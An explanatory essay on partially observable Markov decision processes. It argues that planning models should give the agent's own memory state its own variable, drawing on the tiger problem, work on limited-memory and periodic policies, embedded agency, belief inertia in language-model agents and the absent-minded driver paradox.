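# Why a planning model should represent the agent's own state apart from the world's state

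## The standard planning model and what it leaves out

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act over a series of steps without directly observing the state of the world. The agent can be a robot, a program or a person. Operations researchers developed the theory, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains it for researchers in artificial intelligence. Its opening example is a robot in a large office building. When the robot tries to move, it sometimes stays put or goes too far, and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to its sensors, so it never knows for certain where it is. The paper also mentions factory control, oil exploration and transport logistics. POMDPs are still a common starting point for work on AI agents, and papers from 2026 use them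 both for software that edits a company's records and for robots that move objects.

A POMDP can describe the world in as much detail as the modeller likes, but it does not represent the agent's own state, meaning whatever the agent carries from one step to the next, such as its memory, settings and condition. Leaving this out is often harmless, but in some problems the agent's own state affects what it should do or believe, or what it can want.

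### The definition

A POMDP has seven parts:

- S, a set of states of the world. A state covers everything outside the agent that affects what happens next.
- A, a set of actions.
- O, a set of observations that the agent can receive.
- Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- Observation probabilities P(o | s′, a), which give the chance of observation o when action a has led to state s′.
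- A reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s.
- A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value.

"States of the world" is the standard phrase. It appears in the 1998 paper and in *Decision Processes*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, which adds a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

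The agent's aim is to collect as much discounted reward as it can expect to. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. If the agent could see the state, a policy could simply assign an action to each state. Since it cannot, the policy has to work from what the agent has seen and done. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, write the general case as

aₜ = πₜ(o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

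where π is the policy and the bracket holds the whole history of observations and actions.

Histories get long, so the usual method compresses them into a belief state b, a probability for each state of the world. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b).

The sum combines the old belief with the transition probabilities to give the probability of s′ before the observation. The factor in front weights that probability by how likely the observation is if the state is s′. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, an agent that has b cannot raise its expected reward by also consulting the history. A planner can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observable process, the "belief MDP", and solve that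 instead.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The world has two states, tiger on the left and tiger on the right, and the agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. It receives a reward of 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, and the agent hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random and the problem starts again.

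At the start each side has probability 0.5, and opening a door is worth (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears a growl on the left. Bayes' rule gives

0.85 × 0.5 ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

for a tiger on the left. Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The agent does better to pay 1 and listen again. If the second growl also comes from the left, the belief rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. If the second growl comes from the right, the two cancel and the belief goes back to 0.5.

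Only the lead matters, that is, how many more growls have come from one side than from the other:

| Lead | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Worth of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

For an agent with only one action left, opening a door is better than listening once the belief passes 0.9, which takes two matching growls. The best long-run policy has the same form, in that the agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer growls.

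### Where the first growl goes

The agent should listen again after the first growl on the left but open a door after the second. The tiger has not moved, so the state of the world is the same at both moments, and so is the latest observation. None of the seven parts of the model differs between the two moments. The difference is a fact about the agent, which has already heard one growl when it hears the second.

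The textbook reply is that the policy takes the whole history, including the first growl, as its input. This is mathematically fine, but an agent that evaluates the policy on step two must have stored the first growl, and the model has no place for it. Kaelbling and colleagues' diagram splits the agent into two parts, neither of which is an element of the POMDP: a "state estimator", which holds and updates the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action.

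They also show how small the record can be. For the tiger problem, they replace the belief with a "plan graph", a handful of nodes that each have an action and arrows to other nodes depending on what the agent hears. The agent keeps a pointer to its current node and calculates no probabilities. Starting from even odds, five nodes are enough: no lead, a lead of one growl on either side, and a lead of two on either side. If the growl is right only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait for a lead of five, so the graph needs more nodes. An agent with a full transcript, one with a probability and one with a pointer all open the same doors at the same times, and the POMDP is identical for all three.

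The belief MDP doesn't fix this omission, even though its states are the agent's beliefs, because it assumes that each belief is exactly what Bayes' rule yields from a true model and a complete record. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that its reward function looks odd, because the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They defend the function by pointing out that the estimator uses a correct model of the world, so the beliefs match the true probabilities. This defence works only if the agent cannot make mistakes in keeping its record or updating its beliefs.

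As of 2026, people who build AI agents do not agree on where to put the record. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) keeps to the standard form, in which the state is a company's entire digital workspace (possibly millions of files), the policy takes the full history, and no variable represents the agent. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) gives its robot a compact memory and assigns it to the policy's "context", which belongs to the agent and is separate from anything the environment emits. *Belief Memory* (2026) treats an agent's external memory store as a workable approximation to the belief state, which is too large to compute.

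*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a standard mathematical model of the environment but no clear standard model of the agent. The environment is usually modeled as a Markov decision process or a close relative such as the POMDP. A particular learning algorithm can't serve as the standard model of an agent, because it is only one example of what could be running inside one.

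### What the model takes for granted

Leaving the agent out of a planning model amounts to assuming that the agent will choose actions perfectly. This depends mainly on four assumptions.

The standard model assumes that the agent has unlimited memory. In the tiger problem, each step adds one of three actions and one of two sounds to the history, so there are 6ᵗ possible histories after t steps, or about 60 million after ten. A policy defined on histories needs an entry for each. A policy defined on belief states avoids this list, but the agent then has to store exact real numbers. Theorists call the memory assumption perfect recall, meaning that the agent never forgets anything it has seen or done. Proofs depend on this assumption; Sinha and Mahajan point out, for instance, that perfect recall is what guarantees that an agent in a POMDP never gains by choosing at random.

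The standard model also assumes that the agent computes instantly. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the agent as "interacting synchronously with a world", and it takes exactly one action after each observation before the world moves on. In the tiger problem, the tiger stays where it is however long the agent spends applying Bayes' rule. That update runs over every pair of states, so in a world of a million states it can take a trillion multiplications between one observation and the next action. Sinha and Mahajan note that even the usual approximations are hard to run on a robot's onboard hardware. The modeller can penalize listening, which is an action, but the model includes no action for thinking and so doesn't penalize it.

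The third assumption is that nothing in the world can change the agent's decision rule. Transition probabilities describe how the world moves from one element of S to another, and the policy is not in S. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, gives two examples of what this excludes: a psychedelic mushroom that alters the agent's thinking as well as its sensations, and an anvil that the agent drops on its own head. The tiger problem contains a milder example. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest that the penalty of 100 stands for bodily injury, but an agent that opens the wrong door only loses 100 points. On the next step it goes back to listening, and it hears and calculates as well as before.

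Finally, the world influences the agent's choice only through observations. Given the history hₜ of what the agent has seen and done, its next action does not depend on the true state sₜ, so P(aₜ | hₜ, sₜ) = P(aₜ | hₜ). The tiger's position affects which door the agent opens only through the growls it hears. Likewise, the agent influences the world only through its actions, so two agents that open the same door for different reasons face the same odds. This excludes a zookeeper who has studied the agent and placed the tiger behind the door it was going to choose.

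A program playing a simulated tiger game on a fast computer meets, or nearly meets, all four conditions, but the robot in the office building does not, because it has a small processor, a battery and a body that can fall down the stairs.

### Two senses of "apart"

A model can represent the agent's state apart from the world's without setting the agent itself apart from the world. Representing the state separately means making it a distinct variable, Z, inside the model, with its own update rule, zₜ₊₁ = φ(zₜ, oₜ₊₁, aₜ), and making the agent's action depend on it. The objection to a POMDP is that it places the agent outside the world altogether and lets it interact with the world only through fixed channels.

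The best-known criticism of the second idea is *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). *Embedded Agency* describes Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and observe that our best theories of rational action are mostly about agents like Alexei. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve.

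Almost everything that was easy for Alexei is hard for Emmy. He can treat the game as a function, try each input in his head and pick the one with the best result. Emmy has no such function because her choice is itself a fact about the environment, and it is unclear what it means to compare that choice with others she will never make. She is smaller than her world and cannot store an accurate model of it, whereas Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. She can alter herself, and may change her goals by mistake. She is also made of parts, some of which may start to work against her. Demski and Garrabrant stress that these four features are connected. For example, Emmy can improve herself because she has parts, and a world much larger than she is may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear where her inputs and outputs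 are.

A model can still have a separate variable for the contents of Emmy's memory, even though that memory is a physical part of Emmy's world. Similarly, a model of a house can have one variable for the thermostat's setting and another for the air temperature, even though the thermostat is in the house. Demski and Garrabrant even attribute one of Emmy's problems to too little separation, writing that the agent "doesn't know how to separate itself from the environment". An agent that reasons about itself as just another part of the environment may come to know which action it will take. The alternatives then have probability zero, and the formula for their expected value divides zero by zero.

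Several formal proposals already distinguish the agent's state from the world's without placing the agent outside the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an automaton with its own internal state inside the environment's state space. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), which presents part of a theory that Garrabrant developed, treats the boundary between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide the world. *Agents over Cartesian World Models* adds internal states to a POMDP.

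The two senses also differ in the other direction, because a modeller can add Z to a POMDP and still describe an agent like Alexei. As long as Z changes only by a fixed rule applied to observations and actions, nothing in the world can damage, read or rewrite it. To represent an embedded agent, the model must also let S affect Z other than through observations, or let Z affect S other than through actions.

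### Why not put the agent in the state?

If Emmy's memory is part of the world, it could simply go on the list of things in the world. This is the strongest objection to a separate agent variable, and it has a short proof. Take the world state s and the agent state z together as a single state (s, z). Sinha and Mahajan give the transition probabilities of the pair:

P(s′, z′ | s, z, a) = Σₒ P(s′, o | s, a) · [z′ = φ(z, o, a)],

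where the square bracket equals 1 if the update rule produces z′ and 0 if it does not. The next pair depends only on the present pair and the action, so the pair is Markov. It qualifies as a state in the ordinary sense. For the tiger problem, two positions of the tiger and five values of the lead make ten states in place of two, and the first growl now has a home in S.

Modellers routinely expand the state space so that they can keep the same model definition. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest this in a footnote for cases where the observation depends on the previous state as well as the new one.

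Treating memory as part of the environment also works for building agents. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, compare it to tying a string around a finger. In one of their test problems, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is loaded. The locations in between look the same in both directions, so a cart that reacts only to its latest observation cannot tell which way to go. They put one bit of memory in the environment and gave the learning program actions to set and clear it. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and heads right while it stays set, then clears it at the loading point and heads left. With enough such bits, they argue, the best policy that reacts only to the present input, which includes the bits, makes the whole system behave optimally. *The act of remembering* (2020) defines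 this arrangement generally as a "memory-augmented environment" that consists of the original POMDP and a memory to which the agent can write.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedBrain*, do the same for robots guided by a model that takes in both images and text. They define the state as the environment's state plus the state of the "harness", the software around the model that holds a map, a memory bank and a record of recent steps. Each action has one part that acts on the surroundings and another that edits the memory. On GOAT-Bench, a test in which an agent searches for a series of targets in the same building, the system reached 66.5% of them, against 62.4% for the best earlier method in their comparison. This shows that a system with memory in its state can work, but not that including memory is the better choice, because they did not test the system against one with a different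 formal definition of the state.

If the objection holds everywhere, a separate Z is only a notational convenience. To test an example offered in favour of Z, we can put the agent's state into S, apply the standard definitions and solution methods to the enlarged model, and check whether the agent ends up with the same actions, beliefs and goals as before. The example supports a separate Z only if any of these differ. Showing that an agent has a memory or a body, or that a predictor is watching it, is therefore not enough.

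## An agent with limited memory

In the tiger problem, an agent that stores only a pointer to one of five nodes discards most of what it has heard, yet it opens the same doors as an agent with a full transcript. Few memories are designed this well. A robot that keeps only its last four camera images, or a program that summarizes a long job in a page of notes, loses facts it would later have used. Some standard results about POMDPs do not hold for such agents.

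Sinha and Mahajan study agents whose state follows the update rule zₜ₊₁ = φ(zₜ, oₜ₊₁, aₜ), starting from z₁ = φ₀(o₁), where o₁ is the first observation. The agent chooses its action from zₜ alone, either by a fixed rule aₜ = πₜ(zₜ) or by drawing at random from probabilities that πₜ assigns to the actions. Many familiar agents fit this description, including those that keep a window of their last few observations and actions, step through the nodes of a finite controller, or run a recurrent neural network, which updates a fixed set of numbers with each new input. The belief state also has this form, with Bayes' rule as φ, but an agent can apply Bayes' rule only if it knows the transition and observation probabilities. A learning program usually starts without them, so its designers have to choose another φ and hope that it keeps the information the agent needs.

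### When a summary loses nothing

An agent state is an "information state" if it meets two conditions for every history hₜ and every action aₜ:

- It predicts reward as well as the history does: E[rₜ | hₜ, aₜ] = r̂(zₜ, aₜ) for some function r̂.
- It predicts its own next value as well as the history does: P(zₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = P̂(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) for some transition probabilities P̂.

If the agent state zₜ predicts the next observation as well as the history does, it also predicts its own next value as well as the history does, because φ computes zₜ₊₁ from zₜ, aₜ and that observation.

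In the tiger problem, the lead is an information state if the agent can count without limit, because the lead fixes the probability that the tiger is on each side. The latest growl is not an information state, because it doesn't show whether an earlier one came from the same side. Strictly speaking, the five-node pointer isn't one either. If the agent goes on listening at a lead of two and hears a third matching growl, the pointer stays where it is, although opening the door is now worth more. This doesn't reduce the agent's expected reward under the best policy, which never listens at a lead of two. The two conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a memory to be adequate.

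When they hold, a planner can use dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(z) = maxₐ [ r̂(z, a) + γ · Σ P̂(z′ | z, a) V(z′) ], with the sum over z′.

Sinha and Mahajan's first theorem is that an agent that takes the maximizing action in each information state z does as well as the best policy that uses the whole history. The resulting policy uses the same rule at every step and never randomizes. An agent with an information state therefore gains nothing from tracking time or choosing actions at random, although an agent that forgets can gain from both.

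### A chain of cells that look alike

*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example of what a clock can do. The world is an endless row of cells numbered from 1, and the agent starts in cell 1. The correct action is 0 in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 and so on, with gaps that grow by one each time. In all other cells it is 1. A correct action earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the next cell. A wrong action earns a reward of −1 and sends the agent back to cell 1. The agent sees only whether its cell number is odd or even.

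Nothing in this world is random, so an agent with a full history always knows which cell it is in. It earns 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

Now let z be the latest observation. A fixed deterministic policy has to pick one action for "odd" and one for "even", which makes four policies:

| Action on odd | Action on even | Result | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
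| 1 | 0 or 1 | The agent never leaves cell 1 and loses 1 at every step | −10 |
| 0 | 1 | Cells 1, 2, 1, 2, …; rewards +1, −1, repeating | 1/(1 + γ) = 0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | Cells 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, …; rewards +1, +1, −1, repeating | (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³) = 4.02 |

Randomizing makes almost no difference here. Sinha and colleagues simulated policies with every pair of probabilities in steps of 0.01 and found none that did noticeably better than 4.02.

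The agent does much better with a timetable. If it takes actions 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, one for each cell in order, it earns the full 10 without using its observations. It remembers no more of what it has seen than before, and the only change is that its rule now varies with the time step.

Dynamic programming on z can't find this policy or even rank the fixed ones. It requires a single reward for action 0 on "odd", but that action has a reward of 1 in cell 1 and −1 in cell 3. A planner could average the rewards, weighting each cell by how often the agent is there. Under the policy that always takes action 0, the agent cycles through cells 1, 2 and 3, so "odd" means cell 1 half the time and cell 3 half the time. On "odd", both actions then have an average reward of 0 and are equally likely to lead to an odd or an even cell, so the calculation rates them as equally good. Yet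 switching to action 1 on odd numbers lowers the total from 4.02 to −10. The switch changes which cells the agent visits, so the averages no longer apply.

Dynamic programming replaces everything that happens after the next step with one value, V(zₜ₊₁). This is valid if the past no longer matters once zₜ₊₁ is known. But a forgetful agent can reach the same z by different routes, and its prospects can depend on which route it took.

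### Three states and no observations

In Sinha and Mahajan's other example, choosing actions at random helps. The world has states 0, 1 and 2 and starts in state 0. The agent observes nothing, so z never changes, and a fixed policy is just a probability p of taking action 1.

| State | Action 0: reward | Action 0: next state | Action 1: reward | Action 1: next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 or 1, equally likely |
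| 1 | 0 | 0 or 2, equally likely | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 or 2, equally likely |

The agent does well if it stays in state 2 and keeps taking action 0. To get there from state 0, it has to take action 1 until it reaches state 1, then switch to action 0, which with luck takes it to state 2. An agent that always takes action 0 stays in state 0 and collects −1/(1 − γ), which is −10 at γ = 0.9. An agent that always takes action 1 collects −5.

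Let P₀ and P₁ be the transition matrices for actions 0 and 1, and let r₀ and r₁ be the corresponding lists of rewards. An agent that flips a biased coin and takes action 1 with probability p has the transition matrix Pₚ = (1 − p)P₀ + pP₁ and the rewards rₚ = (1 − p)r₀ + pr₁. Its expected discounted total reward from each starting state is (I − γPₚ)⁻¹rₚ, where I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. From state 0, this total is highest at p of about 0.39, where it is roughly −2.9, a smaller loss than either fixed action gives.

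In this example too, a rule that changes with the time step does better than a randomized one. Suppose the agent takes action 1 four times and action 0 from then on. After the first four actions, it has reached state 1 with probability 15/16, and the whole plan is worth about +0.64. Sinha and Mahajan prove that, in general, an agent never needs to randomize if its rule may change from step to step.

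### One agent as a team

Planning for an agent with limited memory is a problem in decentralized control, the theory of several controllers who share a goal but not their information. Sinha and Mahajan remark that specialists in that field know this well, but that people who work on POMDPs perhaps do not. In slides for a 2025 seminar, Mahajan treats the agent at each time step as a separate decision maker. With perfect recall, each one knows everything the earlier ones knew, plus one more observation. When the agent forgets, the decision maker at step 5 may know things that the one at step 6 does not.

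The members of such a team must choose their rules together. In the chain of cells, the meaning of "odd" at step 3 depends on the rules used at steps 1 and 2, and the best rule for step 1 depends on how the later rules use its result. The absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory, raises the same difficulty.

One member may also act to inform another. Sinha and colleagues describe an agent that starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where a sign shows whether the goal is up or down at the far end. The agent walks along a corridor of 2n identical-looking cells, then must turn the correct way at the junction. If it remembers only its last m observations and actions, m must be greater than 2n, or the sign will have dropped out of the window by the time the agent arrives. An agent with only its latest observation and a clock that counts 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 can turn correctly for any n. It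 sets off at once if the sign points up and waits one tick if the sign points down. In the corridor it moves on counts 0 and 1 and rests on count 2. It then reaches the junction on count 1 if it left at once and on count 2 if it waited, so it turns up on 1 and down on 2.

Sinha and colleagues conclude from this that letting the rule vary with time is fundamentally different from adding memory, but that seems too strong. The agent carries its clock from one step to the next, so the clock is part of the agent's state. Sinha and colleagues themselves note that a policy with period L is a fixed policy on the pair (z, t mod L). The agent also remembers the sign, through the relation between its position and its clock. Neither alone shows which way the sign pointed, so a model can capture this memory only by tracking S and Z together.

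### Planning on the joint state

The joint state (s, z) is Markov even when z is not. Given a fixed policy π(a | z), its value satisfies

When the world is in state s and the agent's memory is in state z, the agent's expected discounted return is V(s, z) = Σₐ π(a | z) · [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′, z′ | s, z, a) V(s′, z′) ], where the inner sum is over s′ and z′.

This is one linear equation for each pair (s, z), so given the transition probabilities, a planner can calculate the exact value of any forgetful policy. It can then improve the policy in small steps until no small change helps. It can't choose the best action separately for each pair, as it would in a fully observable problem, because the action would then depend on s, which the agent can't see.

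To find the best policy that may vary with time, Sinha and Mahajan take the position of a designer who writes the agent's rules in advance and sees nothing while it runs. The designer keeps a probability distribution ξ over joint states. At each step the designer chooses a whole rule π, which assigns an action to every agent state, and the distribution then moves to

ξ′(s′, z′) = Σ ξ(s, z) π(a | z) P(s′, z′ | s, z, a), with the sum over s, z and a.

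The best plan comes from a dynamic program over these distributions:

V(ξ) = max over π of [ r(ξ, π) + γ V(ξ′) ],

where r(ξ, π) is the expected reward at this step. In the three-state example, the designer starts with all the probability on state 0. After four rounds of action 1 the distribution is 1/16 on state 0 and 15/16 on state 1, and the designer switches to action 0. The proof that a coin is unnecessary also comes from here. For a given ξ, the quantity in square brackets is a convex function of π, and a convex function over the set of randomized rules reaches its maximum at a corner of the set, where the rule is deterministic.

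The designer's problem is itself a POMDP. Its hidden state is (s, z), it has no observations, and each of its "actions" is a rule for the agent. Standard theory applies again, but the problem is large. With four actions and ten agent states, there are 4¹⁰ (about a million) deterministic rules to consider at every step, and the distributions ξ form a continuous space.

The objection to a separate Z is right that the joint state appears in the solution, but the standard method applied to the joint state still gives the wrong answer. In the tiger problem, an agent that remembers only the latest growl never becomes confident enough to open a door, so its best policy is to listen forever. If the modeller adds the latest growl to the world state and gives the enlarged problem to an ordinary POMDP solver, the solver calculates beliefs from the whole history. It then returns the usual policy of waiting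 for a lead of two, which this agent can't follow. To get the correct answer, the modeller has to add that the action may depend only on z, and the definition of a POMDP doesn't provide for this restriction. Peshkin and colleagues, who put their cart's one bit of memory into the environment, had to add the same restriction by making the learning program react only to its present input.

### Learning with a clock

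The designer has to know how the world works, but a program that learns by trial and error usually doesn't, and it never sees the world's state s. In Q-learning, a common method, the program keeps a table of estimates Q(z, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state z. After each step it moves the relevant entry a little toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Designers often run Q-learning on an agent state as though it were Markov. The table still converges under fairly mild conditions, but its final values depend on how the agent behaved during training. This is because each entry averages over hidden states that look alike to the agent, and the agent's behavior determines how often it meets each of them. The averages in the chain of cells went wrong for the same reason.

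The resulting policy also uses the same rule at every step. A timetable that never repeats has infinitely many entries, too many to learn, so Sinha and colleagues consider timetables that repeat every L steps. For the chain of cells they checked every deterministic policy with a period of up to ten:

| Period L | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
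| Best total | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

A longer period is not always better. With an odd period L, the agent can use the clock and the odd-even observation together to tell 2L successive steps apart. With an even period, the clock repeats what the observation shows as long as the agent is in step with it, so a period of 10 does no better than a period of 5. Staying in step also matters. With a period of 3, one policy gets the agent through seven cells before its first mistake, but the agent then returns to cell 1 at the wrong point in its timetable and makes another mistake at once. That policy is worth 7.03. The best policy with this period takes the wrong action in cell 6, which returns the agent to cell 1 just as the timetable restarts.

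To learn such policies, Sinha and colleagues keep L tables, one for each position of the clock, and update each table from the next one in the cycle. They prove that the tables converge and test the method on a problem with six states, two actions and two observations, in which the agent state is the latest observation and γ is 0.9. The best fixed deterministic policy was worth 2.633, and the best with a period of two, which uses a clock with two positions, was worth 6.793.

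Whether the program learned to do this depended on how it practiced. With one alternating practice policy, it found the optimum of 6.793. When that policy's probabilities for even and odd steps were swapped, it reached only 0.532, far below the best policy without a clock. Practicing with a fair coin led to 1.064, the same result as ordinary Q-learning with a fair coin. A coin treats even and odd steps alike, so the two tables come out the same. Sinha and colleagues write that periodicity "is not a magic bullet" and leave open how to choose a good practice policy.

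Another approach is to train the memory itself so that it comes closer to an information state. Suppose a planner solves the dynamic program for V(z) with an approximate model of rewards and of the agent state's own transitions. Let ε be the discounted average error in the predicted reward and δ the corresponding error in the predicted next agent state. Sinha and Mahajan show that the resulting policy falls short of the best history-based policy by at most

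2/(1 − γ) · [ ε + γδρ ],

where ρ measures how much the planner's value function varies from one agent state to another. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 20, so small errors can allow a large loss, but the bound does say what to reduce. They report experiments in which researchers trained recurrent networks to lower ε and δ as well as to earn reward. This improved learning significantly in the larger and more complicated environments of Minigrid, a collection of simple grid worlds.

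### Transcripts and notes in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text about the task so far and writes the next action. In the widespread "ReAct" style, the model writes out some reasoning before each action, and the software adds every action and observation to a transcript that the model reads at the next step. The transcript is the agent state, and φ is the operation of appending to it. (Whether the transcript really belongs to the agent or to its surroundings depends on where one draws the boundary.)

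Published definitions tend to leave out the agent's own state. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) defines a POMDP for agents that carry out household tasks and adds a set of instructions to the usual parts. Z in this definition stands for the observation function, not the agent's state. The paper introduces the agent's belief afterwards, as something that the agent has to maintain and that ReAct-style agents leave implicit in the transcript.

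While the transcript is complete, it equals the history, so it is an information state. On a long job, the transcript eventually exceeds the amount of text that the model can read at once, and the software has to drop the oldest entries or replace them with a summary. Sinha and Mahajan give a window of recent entries as an example of an agent state that generally fails the two conditions. Like the walker in the T-shaped maze, an agent with such a window may do better with different rules at different stages of the job than with one rule throughout.

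An agent with a complete transcript may still fail to act on what is in it. Wang and colleagues studied agents in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text. In one example, an agent that needs a knife observes one on the table in front of it, then reasons that it still has to find a knife and goes off to search. They found that this neglect was the main kind of failure in unsuccessful attempts, both for agents that were only prompted and for agents trained with reinforcement learning.

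To see what goes wrong, they collected 100 cases of neglect from two kinds of trained agents. One kind had learned by imitating example solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. For each case they wrote a yes-or-no question about the fact that the agent had overlooked, added it to the transcript, and compared how strongly the model leaned toward "yes" and toward "no". They subtracted the leaning that the model showed when it saw the question without any transcript, then set the sign so that a positive score meant a correct belief. They took this measurement at three moments:

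- Before the action that led to the overlooked observation, the score was close to zero, so the agent had no firm view.
- After the action but before the observation, the agent had a strong and wrong belief, apparently based on what it expected the action to do.
- After the observation, the score rose slightly but stayed negative.

Wang and colleagues call this "belief inertia". To test cause and effect, they added a true description of the environment's state to the transcript in the same cases. The scores became positive, and both kinds of agents completed considerably more tasks.

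Wang and colleagues chose the 100 cases because the agent had ignored an observation, so a wrong belief at the last moment is hardly surprising. The informative finding is that the error appears before the observation arrives. The added description covered the state of the environment, not just the overlooked fact, so it may have helped in ways other than correcting one belief.

Belief inertia differs from forgetting because the observation is still in the transcript. The standard model excludes belief inertia even if the world state is enlarged to include the transcript, because the standard solution assumes that the agent reads the transcript perfectly. To predict the search for the knife, a modeller needs a variable for the agent's current beliefs, with an update rule that can differ from Bayes' rule.

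Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, "Estimate-Verify-Update", that makes this variable explicit. The agent keeps a written summary of what it believes about its surroundings. At each step it writes down what it expected its last action to do, compares this with the new observation, and rewrites the summary. The new summary depends on the previous summary, the new observation and the last action, as in zₜ₊₁ = φ(zₜ, oₜ₊₁, aₜ).

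Wang and colleagues added this procedure to nine combinations of model and method and tested each on three benchmarks, on task types the agents had seen in training and on types they had not. The success rate rose in all 54 comparisons, by 0.7 to 31.6 percentage points. The gains were smallest (0.7 to 3.1 points) for DeepSeek V3.2, a large model, when it already reasoned in the ReAct style. They were often much larger for small models trained to use the procedure. For example, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning rose from 52.8% to 70.8% on unfamiliar task types in ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simple science experiments in text.

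In a standard POMDP, an agent can never do better by replacing its history with a summary, because it could always work out the summary from the history. These agents did do better with a summary, though part of the improvement may come simply from writing more text before each action. This result is hard to describe in a model whose only record is the history, because the agents that did better saw less of the history.

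## A driver who cannot tell which exit he has reached

The designer in the last section wrote a forgetful agent's rules in advance, and the agent only had to follow them. But an agent may stop partway through a task and ask whether its rule still makes sense. To answer, it needs a belief about where it is in the task, and it isn't obvious what that belief should be if its own state is the same at two points.

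Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4, he has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in the bar, but he has no outside aid, such as a note on the dashboard.

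Piccione and Rubinstein call this kind of forgetting "absentmindedness". Game theorists group the decision points that an agent cannot tell apart into an "information set", which corresponds to one value of the agent state z. An agent is absentminded if two points on the same path belong to one information set. Someone who forgets what a road sign said isn't absentminded in this sense, because the two situations he confuses could never occur on the same trip.

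### The plan and the second thoughts

The driver is in the same state z at both exits, so his policy is a single number p, the probability of driving on. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². In the bar, the policy is therefore worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting is worth 0, always driving on is worth 1, and tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25. The slope of V is 4 − 6p, so the best policy is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

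Suppose the driver adopts this plan and comes to an exit. If he made the trip many times, he would meet the first exit every time and the second on a fraction p of the trips. His credence (degree of belief) that he is at the first exit should then be

α = 1/(1 + p) = 3/5.

From the first exit, driving on with probability p at each exit is worth 4p − 3p². From the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

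α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

With α fixed at 3/5, the planned p = 2/3 is worth 1.6. The best choice is p = 1/3, which is worth 1.8, so he wants to exit more often than he planned. But he will reason the same way at both exits, and using p = 1/3 at both earns him only 1 on average.

Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because nothing has happened to justify a change of mind. The driver knew in the bar that he would come to an exit, and he still wants the same things.

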